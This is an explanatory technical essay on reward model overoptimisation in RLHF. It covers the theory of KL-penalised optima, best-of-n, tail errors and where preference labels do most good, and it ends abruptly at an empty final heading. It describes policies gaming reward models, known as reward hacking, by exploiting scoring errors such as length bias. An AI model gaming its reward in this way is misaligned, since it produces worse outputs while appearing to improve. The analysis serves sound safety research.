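# Where in the quality range to spend preference labels so that reward models resist reward hacking

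## Reward models, overoptimisation and the allocation question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of their outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, such as giving advice or writing a story. The developer collects judgements on pairs of outputs, fits a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then trains the language model, called the policy, towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Judgements cost money, whether they come from people or from an AI judge, and a policy can produce far more outputs than anyone can afford to judge, so the developer has to choose which outputs to have judged.

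### From preference labels to a score

A preference label records which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The label marks the second answer as better, but does not record how much better it is or whether it is any good. Labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

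The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an output is e raised to its score r, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

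This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each label compares two outputs for the same prompt. A score of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs for that prompt.

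To build a reward model, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises, over all labels, the loss

−log P(preferred output beats rejected output)

with P computed from the model's own scores. A preferred output that leads by two points adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that trails by two points adds 2.13. If the model's internal features stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two outputs, as Liu and colleagues show. The reward model picks up whatever features went with winning in the labelled pairs (correctness, perhaps, but also length or a confident tone) and carries them over to outputs that nobody has labelled. What it assigns is a proxy score. True quality is how good the output is by the standard that the labels are meant to capture.

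### Two ways of optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy draws outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the outputs that did well. The starting point of training, π₀, is the reference policy. The standard objective for the trained policy π is to maximise

(average proxy score of outputs from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL divergence, measured here in nats. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the output is under π than under π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives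 the objective's exact solution, which multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 0.5, if one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about seven.

Best-of-n needs no training of the policy at all. One draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers usually give its KL divergence as

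log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. It is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which holds for long texts and moderate n. With just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

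Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model, by replacing the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π/π₀). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies the online version, in which a judge model labels new pairs of the policy's outputs throughout training, so the judge's errors still affect the policy.

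### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

By 2022 researchers had often seen that too much optimisation against a reward model made outputs worse, but measuring the effect carefully with human labels would have been too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the ground truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always in favour of the output it scored higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores, which they could compute for any output at any time.

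The two curves start out together and then part. The proxy score keeps climbing as the policy moves away from the reference policy, while the gold score climbs, flattens and falls. This is overoptimisation. When a policy gains proxy score by exploiting the reward model's errors and not by improving, the name is reward hacking. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

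best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

This β is a fitted constant and is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both that distance and the height of the peak. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favour noise, but true quality would still rise with the proxy score. Outside the training range, that relationship can fail. For example, longer answers may be better in every labelled pair but stop being better at lengths that no labelled pair contained. Optimisation leads directly to such outputs. *Reward Model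 Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same mechanism, in which the optimised policy produces outputs unlike those in the labelled data and the reward model still has to score them.

A stronger KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping early, giving the same gold score at any given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more labels raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Training for four passes over the same labels made no difference, but one pass over four times as many labels gave substantially better results.

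Coste and colleagues later reproduced this pattern with public models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found it in a newer kind of training, where a language model sets the reward by checking medical answers against a list of criteria. They graded the policy every 20 steps with this training judge and with a stronger judge that served as the gold standard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

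Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The plain logarithm fits almost as well, but linear and square-root growth do not fit. Their theoretical argument is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M outputs lies only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4.

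With returns that flat, choosing labels better might help more than collecting more of them. The law of Aouad and colleagues does not settle this, because their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the outputs. They leave adaptive collection, where earlier answers guide later choices, to future work.

The choice of where to spend labels probably matters, because the harm from a reward model's errors depends on whether they fall on outputs that optimisation favours. A reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no harm, since it still ranks outputs exactly as true quality does, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. Higher average accuracy also does not guarantee a better policy. Raychev and colleagues trained a separate policy with each of several checkpoints of a judge model. The checkpoint that agreed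 with the gold model on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs produced a policy that the gold model rated higher than the policy from a later checkpoint, which agreed on 82.3%.

### Three orderings of the same outputs

A developer who has a fixed label budget and can choose which outputs to label could sort them into three tiers by true quality relative to the reference policy. The low tier is below the policy's average. The middle tier is above average but still common. The high tier is the best tenth of what the policy produces, or an even smaller top fraction. The advice to spend labels at the top becomes unclear when applied to a specific case.

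Take a single prompt, whether antibiotics help against a cold, and ten possible outputs. The numbers are invented.

| Output | True quality | Tier | Proxy score | Share of reference policy's draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | high | 0.9 | 1% |
| B | 9 | high | 2.1 | 3% |
| C | 8 | high | 1.4 | 6% |
| D | 7 | middle | 1.8 | 16% |
| E | 6 | middle | 1.6 | 22% |
| F | 5 | low | 1.3 | 20% |
| G | 4 | low | 1.0 | 14% |
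| H | 3 | low | 0.7 | 10% |
| I | 2 | low | 2.6 | 6% |
| J | 1 | low | 3.0 | 2% |

The developer has bought four labels so far: D beats F, E beats G, E beats H and F beats G. The better output in each pair is also the longer one, and the reward model has learned to score length, giving one point per hundred words. Output A, which is correct and 90 words long, scores poorly. Output J, which confidently recommends antibiotics in 300 words, gets the highest score.

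This reward model does reasonably well on the usual checks. It gets all four labels right, and it correctly ranks two different outputs drawn from the reference policy 75% of the time. Under best-of-n, however, the average true quality of the output it keeps rises from 5.3 at n = 1 to 5.6 at n = 2, then falls to 4.2 at n = 10 and 1.1 at n = 100, while the average proxy score rises from 1.5 to 1.8, 2.4 and 2.9. An example with only ten outputs and one bad feature is therefore enough to reproduce the shape of the gold and proxy curves.

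The top three outputs by true quality are A, B and C. The top three by proxy score, which make up the high-score region, are J, I and B. The top three by frequency are E, F and D. Only B appears in more than one list.

A developer who wants to label the outputs with the highest true quality can't identify A, B and C before someone has judged them, and two random draws both land in the high tier only once in a hundred times. Proxy scores are readily available, but sorting by them brings up J and I, the two worst outputs in the table. Labelling the high-score region and labelling the high tier can therefore send the budget to opposite ends of the quality range. A developer who labels random pairs from the policy, as Gao and colleagues did, by default allocates labels according to how often each output occurs. Here that would put most of the labels on D, E, F and G, which the reward model already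 ranks correctly among themselves.

The frequency column also changes as soon as optimisation begins. Outputs I and J make up 8% of the reference policy's draws but 57% of what best-of-10 keeps, which is why errors among the highest-scoring outputs come to matter more than errors elsewhere. A policy's frontier is the range of outputs it will produce after optimisation, and a new label can target either the frontier or the current policy. If the developer could collect one more label, it could compare A with B, D with J, or E with F. In each pair, one or both outputs are at the top of one of the three orderings, and each comparison would correct a different part of the reward model, or none of it.

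## How optimisation shifts weight to the highest-scoring outputs

Under the standard KL-penalised objective, the weight that optimisation gives an output grows exponentially with its proxy score, and so does the harm that an error in that score can do. This is the main theoretical argument for collecting preference labels at the top of the quality range. However, outputs with high proxy scores are not necessarily good, and how much weight they receive also depends on how hard the developer optimises.

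### The exact optimum

With r(y) for the proxy score of an output y, the exact solution that Beirami and colleagues give reads

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant. The proof that this is the optimum is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact version. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π, and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

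β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result through control theory in the 2000s and reinforcement learning around 2010, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution.

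Under π*, raising an output's score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds relative to any other output by a fixed factor. If the reward model scores one output 0.1 too high, the error multiplies those odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. In the invented antibiotics example, with β = 0.5, output J (the worst answer, with the highest score) rises from 2% of the reference policy's draws to 22% of the optimised policy's. Output A, the best answer, falls from 1% to 0.2%. At β = 0.2, the two bad answers, I and J, make up 97% of the optimised policy's draws.

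Differentiating the formula shows what a small error costs. If the score of output y goes up by a small amount δ, the average true quality of the policy's outputs changes by about

δ · π*(y) · (true quality of y − average true quality under π*) / β

An error in an output's score therefore matters in proportion to how often the optimised policy produces that output and how far the output's quality is from the policy's average. Even for a high-scoring output, the error can matter little if the output is about as good as everything else the policy produces.

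### From true quality to proxy score

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the exact optimum to work out which errors do the most harm. They describe a reward model by a function f that maps true quality to proxy score, so an output of true quality 0.7 receives the score f(0.7). A perfect reward model has f(q) = q.

Let R be the true quality of a random output from the reference policy, and let F(R) be the share of the reference policy's outputs that are worse than it. Their Proposition 1 expresses three properties of the optimised policy as averages (written E) over R:

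average true quality = E[R · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)]

win rate = E[F(R) · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)]

KL divergence = E[(f(R)/β) · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)] − log E[e^(f(R)/β)]

The win rate is the chance that an output of the optimised policy beats a fresh output of the reference policy. Each line is the ordinary average with every output reweighted by e^(f(R)/β), then averaged over prompts. The results depend on the distribution of quality and the shape of f, but not otherwise on the texts.

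Theorem 1 adds two assumptions. The first is that true quality is uniform between 0 and 1, so an output of quality 0.7 beats 70% of the reference policy's outputs, and the win rate equals the average true quality. The second is that the proxy scores are uniform too, so f can reorder outputs but can't change the distribution of scores.

The KL divergence then no longer depends on f. In the third formula, true quality appears only inside f(R), which is just the proxy score. If proxy scores have the same distribution whatever the errors, the KL divergence is the same as well:

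KL = ((1/β − 1) · e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log β − log(e^(1/β) − 1)

For β of 0.1 or less this is very nearly log(1/β) − 1. Choosing β fixes how far the policy moves, and the errors decide only whether the move does any good. That makes it possible to compare reward models with different errors at equal optimisation, using the second part of the theorem:

win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

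Here u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the outputs that receive it. The remaining factors give the density of the optimised policy at that score.

Zhang and colleagues computed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for four patterns:

- a correct reward model, f(q) = q;
- a fully reversed one, f(q) = 1 − q;
- one that is correct except in the top share c, where it reverses the order, so that the very best output scores 1 − c;
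- one that reverses the order in the bottom share c and is correct above it.

They found that when the reward model makes errors at the top, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows, much as the gold scores of Gao and colleagues did. When the model ranks only a small top share correctly, such as a tenth, the win rate quickly approaches the optimal curve at moderate divergence. Even the lowest win rates they traced were close to optimal once the correctly ranked share reached about 40%. They concluded that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region, and that a reward model that can rank high-quality outputs accurately is good enough to guide training. Their experiments with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, start from these conclusions.

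### What the integral gives in numbers

The figures below come from evaluating the win-rate integral using Theorem 1, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them. The last column shows their fourth pattern with c = 0.9, where the reward model ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of everything below it.

| β | KL (nats) | Best-of-n at the same KL | Policy's mass on the best-scored tenth | Win rate, perfect proxy | Win rate, top tenth reversed | Win rate, only top tenth right |
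|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | n = 4 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | n = 9 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | n = 19 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | n = 49 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | n = 99 | over 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The translation into best-of-n is reasonable because the two methods weight scores in nearly the same way. When scores are uniform, best-of-n gives score u the density n · u^(n−1), which behaves near the top like an exponential with n in place of 1/β. In worked examples, Beirami and colleagues found that the win rate of best-of-n was very close to the best possible at each KL divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that matches the exponentially weighted policy almost exactly when scores are uniform.

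At β = 0.1, reward model errors in the lower half of the score range have little effect, because that half keeps only 0.7% of the policy's mass. Reversing the order of the entire lower half reduces the win rate from 0.900 to 0.898, while reversing the upper half instead reduces it to 0.60. Both reward models misorder the same number of pairs, so accuracy on random pairs would not tell them apart. These effects of errors do not settle where labels should go, since a label on one output also changes the scores of others that share its features.

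Which of the last two columns has the higher win rate depends on the amount of optimisation. At 1.30 nats, a reward model that orders the top tenth backwards gives a win rate of 0.89, almost as good as a perfect one, while a model that orders only the top tenth correctly gives 0.64. At 0.65 nats, the model with only the top tenth right does slightly worse than no optimisation. By 2.91 nats it is ahead, 0.97 to 0.92. Both models give 0.925 at about 2.4 nats. For best-of-n itself, the crossover comes at n = 29.

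So the second conclusion of Zhang and colleagues holds at 3 nats but not at 1.3. When a developer draws eight answers and keeps the best, more than a third of the selected answers still come from the middle of the quality range, so the reward model needs to be accurate there. Accuracy in the middle matters little when the developer trains hard against the reward model.

The range past the crossover seems more relevant in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1. If the scores were uniform and training reached the optimum, the KL divergence would be 3.6 nats, well past the crossover. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Taken literally, their rule reaches 2.4 nats once pM is about 11.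 The rule specifies how the budget should grow, not its exact size, but it still gives developers with large label sets good reason to optimise past the crossover.

The first conclusion also needs qualifying, because reversing the order inside the top tenth causes only mild overoptimisation. The win rate peaks at 0.925 near 2.3 nats and then declines towards 0.90. More optimisation can't push it below 0.90, because even the worst output in the top tenth beats 90% of the reference policy's outputs. In general, reversing the order within the top share c lowers the win rate by at most c, so the win rate can collapse only if c is large or the reward model makes a different kind of error.

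"Only the top tenth right" also gives the reward model an advantage beyond correct order within the top tenth, because none of the lower 90% ever scores above a member of that tenth. At β = 0.02, a reward model that identifies the top tenth but scores its members in random order, with the rest ranked correctly, has a win rate of 0.95, halfway between the 0.92 for reversed order and the 0.98 for a perfect proxy. Sorting excellent outputs from very good ones therefore gains a few points, while most of the gain comes from keeping everything else out of the top scores.

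### High scores without high quality

In the third and fourth patterns, the tenth of outputs with the highest proxy scores is also the tenth with the highest true quality, so "high-reward region" can safely refer to either. In the theorem, however, the exponential weight is e^(u/β), where u is the proxy score. A terrible output therefore gets a great deal of weight if the reward model scores it highly, and an excellent output gets almost none if the model scores it poorly.

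Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, state the best-of-n version of the integral in a form that makes this visible. They replace f⁻¹(u) with Q(u), the average true quality of all outputs whose score lies at rank u, where u = 0.99 means that 99% of the reference policy's outputs score lower. The average true quality of what best-of-n keeps is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Outputs with the same score may now differ in quality, and the same replacement works in Theorem 1. Gui and colleagues proved that the quality of best-of-n can fall as n grows only if Q turns downward somewhere, and that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than Q. The effect of an extra draw depends mainly on Q near rank 1 − 1/n.

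Now suppose that the best-scored 1% of outputs have a true quality of only 0.2, and that the reward model is right about everything else. The calculation gives:

| β | KL (nats) | Mass on the bad 1% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 9.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 39% | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 4.30 | 86% | 0.31 |

Average quality peaks at about 0.83 near 1.5 nats, then falls below the reference policy's 0.5. Reversing the top tenth did not cause this collapse, even though it affected ten times as many outputs. If these 1% had truly been the best outputs in reversed order, the loss could not have exceeded 0.01.

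The formula for small errors explains the difference. Suppose a policy's outputs average 0.9 in true quality, and it produces two outputs equally often, one of quality 0.98 and one of quality 0.2. The same scoring error changes the average quality nearly nine times as much when it falls on the second output, because that output's quality is 0.7 from the average, compared with 0.08 for the first. Labels in the high-score region are therefore most valuable when they expose a low-quality output that the reward model has overrated. In the antibiotics example, this favours comparing D with J over comparing A with B, at least until J's score has come down.

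One way bad outputs can reach the top scores is through a spurious feature, such as length, that raises the proxy score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models that score as α times true quality plus (1 − α) times the spurious feature. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by one factor for quality and another for the spurious feature. With α = 0.8, a lead of 0.5 in the spurious feature adds 0.1 to the score, which multiplies the output's odds by 148 when the KL penalty weight β is 0.02. Gans shows that the spurious factor can come to dominate the selection as the KL penalty weakens, and gives an example in which optimisation lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

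A difference in spread is enough as well, without any reversal on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and later deteriorates. The best-scored wrong answer catches up with the best-scored correct one at roughly

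n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by one point and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the formula gives n = 7. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, it gives about 3,000. The formula only approximates the best n to leading order, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to the upper end of the score distribution. A reward model can score the correct answer higher in most comparisons and still give its highest scores to wrong answers.

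### How well the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues justify assuming uniform quality because it suits the analysis of best-of-n and makes win rate and average quality coincide. The assumption is harmless for true quality, because one can measure an output's quality by the share of reference outputs it beats, and that measure is uniform by construction, ties aside. The assumption is more restrictive for proxy scores. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, so one can always replace them with ranks. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the scores themselves, which are not uniform. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine sets of reward-model scores on competition mathematics problems. The bulk of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but the top fifth closely followed a normal curve.

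If scores were exactly normal instead of uniform, optimisation would put more weight on the very best-scored outputs but also leave more outside the best-scored tenth. A policy optimised to 2.91 nats would put 53% of its mass on the best-scored 1% and 25% on the best-scored 0.1%, compared with 39% and 5% for uniform scores. It would leave 13% outside the best-scored tenth, compared with 0.7% for uniform scores. The order of the two flawed reward models would still flip, but at about 3.3 nats instead of 2.4. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise treats the shape of the score distribution near its maximum as a critical factor, because rare, extreme scores can dominate the reweighting. The crossover is therefore a rough guide, and anyone using it would have to recompute it from their own reward model's scores.

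The requirement that f be one-to-one is unrealistic, since it gives equally good outputs equal scores. The mathematics works without it, as the curve Q shows, but dropping it changes which errors the analysis covers. The two partial patterns that Zhang and colleagues chose keep each output in its own part of the range, so they leave out the bad outputs with top scores that do the most damage.

Gui and colleagues looked for such outputs in 13 real reward models, using five tasks with checkable answers and existing pools of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the four best-scored responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions all came from one set of Python programming problems. On those problems, one reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 0.059 in correctness by n = 32. For three others, any selection reduced correctness,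 by up to 0.171 at n = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure confined to the top scores at predicting where a cap on n would help (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is chance).

This is evidence against treating the top as a separate problem, since reward models that ranked well overall mostly ranked well there too. But it covers only moderate optimisation. Gui and colleagues proved that a defect confined to the top share δ of scores can change the result of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the quality range. For the top 1%, this limit is 4% at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64. A pool of 32 responses provides little information about the highest-scoring thousandth, and a policy trained to 4 or 5 nats gives that thousandth a lot of weight.

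The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimum, π*, but gradient training moves towards it gradually and usually stops short. Aouad and colleagues computed the exponentially weighted policy directly, by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. Its peak gain in gold score grew with the number of comparisons in the same way as that of best-of-n. This tests the formula but does not show how closely a trained policy follows it.

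An alternative analysis, in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), bounds the harm without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. The bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied its labels, multiplied by a coverage factor of √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much more often some outputs appear under the policy than in the labelled data. If the labels come from the reference policy and scores are uniform, the factor is about √(1/(2β)), which is 2.2 at β = 0.1, 5 at β = 0.02 and 10 at β = 0.005. It falls to 1 if the labelled outputs come from the optimised policy. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't show which errors a given reward model will make. It does give a reason to label what the optimised policy will produce, whether those outputs are good or bad.

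## Extreme errors and the difficulty of estimating a tail

The output with the highest proxy score tends to be one that the reward model has overrated, even when the model's errors average out to zero. The harm depends on how likely very large errors are, and on whether they fall on good outputs or mediocre ones.

### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decisions in general. In the paper's example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the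 estimate by 0.85.

Reward models face the same problem, except that the options differ in true quality. Write V for an output's true quality, X for the reward model's error and U = V + X for the proxy score. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². An output with score u then has an average true quality of

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

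Let m_n be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The highest of n scores averages m_n · √(σ_V² + σ_X²), so the expected true quality of the best of n is

m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

With σ_V = 1, the formulas give:

| n | Quality, no error | Score, σ_X = 1 | Quality, σ_X = 1 | Score, σ_X = 2 | Quality, σ_X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
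| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Error makes up half of the winning score when σ_X is 1 and four fifths when σ_X is 2. True quality still rises with n in every column. A developer who knew the two variances could correct the scores by shrinking them all by the same factor, but this would not change which output wins. The winner's curse therefore makes proxy scores too optimistic and slows improvement, but it does not by itself make outputs worse. Outputs can get worse only if the errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, or if they depend on quality.

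### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when extreme errors cancel the benefit of optimisation. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power-law, log-normal and Student's t-distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

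The distinction matters because the KL penalty for rare events can be small. Suppose a policy shifts its probabilities so that one output in a thousand scores above 1,000. If the chance of a score above x was originally 1/x³, the average score rises by about 1.5 points and the KL divergence is 0.013 nats. If that chance was e^(−x), the average rises by one point and the divergence is 0.99 nats. With standard normal scores, the divergence is about 500 nats. With a power law, the policy can get the same average gain with a divergence closer and closer to zero by producing higher scores less often.

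Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close can hardly improve it. Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow policies with enormous proxy scores and almost no gain in quality. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve the outputs, not that it necessarily makes them worse.

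A standard KL penalty, however strong, does not rule out such policies. The exact optimum would use the weight e^(U/β), but that weight has an infinite average when U is heavy-tailed, so no optimum exists. However, the theorem shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve quality.

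They found the same divide when they modelled optimisation as keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 101 is only 3% less likely than one above 100. High quality then barely helps an output pass the threshold. Outputs usually pass because of a huge error, so the quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average. With standard normal errors, an error above 101 is more than 10^43 times less likely than one above 100, so one extra point of quality makes an output far more likely to pass.

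Gui and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which true quality has an upper limit and errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. Best-of-n then improves quality up to a plateau. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the Laplace scale is 0.5, their formula puts the plateau at 0.66. As n grows, quality approaches 1 with normal errors and returns to 0.5 with heavy-tailed errors.

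### What independence buys

For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues proved that average true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper limit. The exponential weight shows why:

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels. At a given β, the optimised policy is exactly as good as it would be with a perfect reward model. But it moves further from the reference policy, because it also favours outputs with high errors. When V and X are normally distributed, its KL divergence is (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²), compared with σ_V²/(2β²) for a perfect reward model.

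Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate independence, and they show that a natural weaker condition, that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, is not enough. In their counterexample, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for outputs with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all other outputs.

The best tenth of outputs starts at V = 1.28, so this reward model scores the whole high tier perfectly. To score above 4, an output from outside the noisy band needs a quality above 4, which only 3 outputs in 100,000 have. An output of average quality needs an error of two standard deviations, which is far more common. As a result, 99.8% of the outputs that score above 4 come from the noisy band. Numerical integration gives:

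| Score threshold | Share of outputs above it | Their average true quality | Average quality of the same share, perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 0.57 | 5.11 |

Keeping the top 2% by score gives worse outputs than keeping the top 37%. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0, the reference policy's average, as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, because better outputs within the band need smaller errors to pass, and with normal errors this advantage grows with the threshold. The counterexample still works, since almost all outputs that pass a high threshold are middling, whereas average quality would have risen without limit if errors were independent of quality.

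Gui and colleagues explain this with a more general result. If errors are normal and their variance depends on quality, extremely high scores come from the quality level where the variance is largest. Optimisation therefore gives average quality in the limit if the variance peaks there and tapers off on both sides, but it ends up worse than picking at random if the variance peaks among poor outputs. Gui and colleagues simulated six settings in which the errors grew as quality fell, and in four of them the quality of best-of-n outputs clearly began to fall as n increased. In one of those four, the reward model still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828.

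Ordinary ranking accuracy can miss this problem because it measures typical comparisons. In the counterexample, an output of quality 3 outscores a random output from the noisy band 93% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-2 beats a single draw if and only if the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. For very large n, only the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers matter.

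In the counterexample, comparing two high-tier outputs would teach the reward model nothing, because it already scores both correctly. The useful labels would compare strong outputs with middling ones that have high scores. This weakens the case for labelling the high tier, although the example is artificial. Middling outputs can be bad in many ways, and a reward model may be accurate on the common kinds but wildly wrong about a rare one. This can happen even though labelling random pairs puts most labels on common, middling outputs, which should make a reward model more accurate there than at the top.

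### The tails of real reward models

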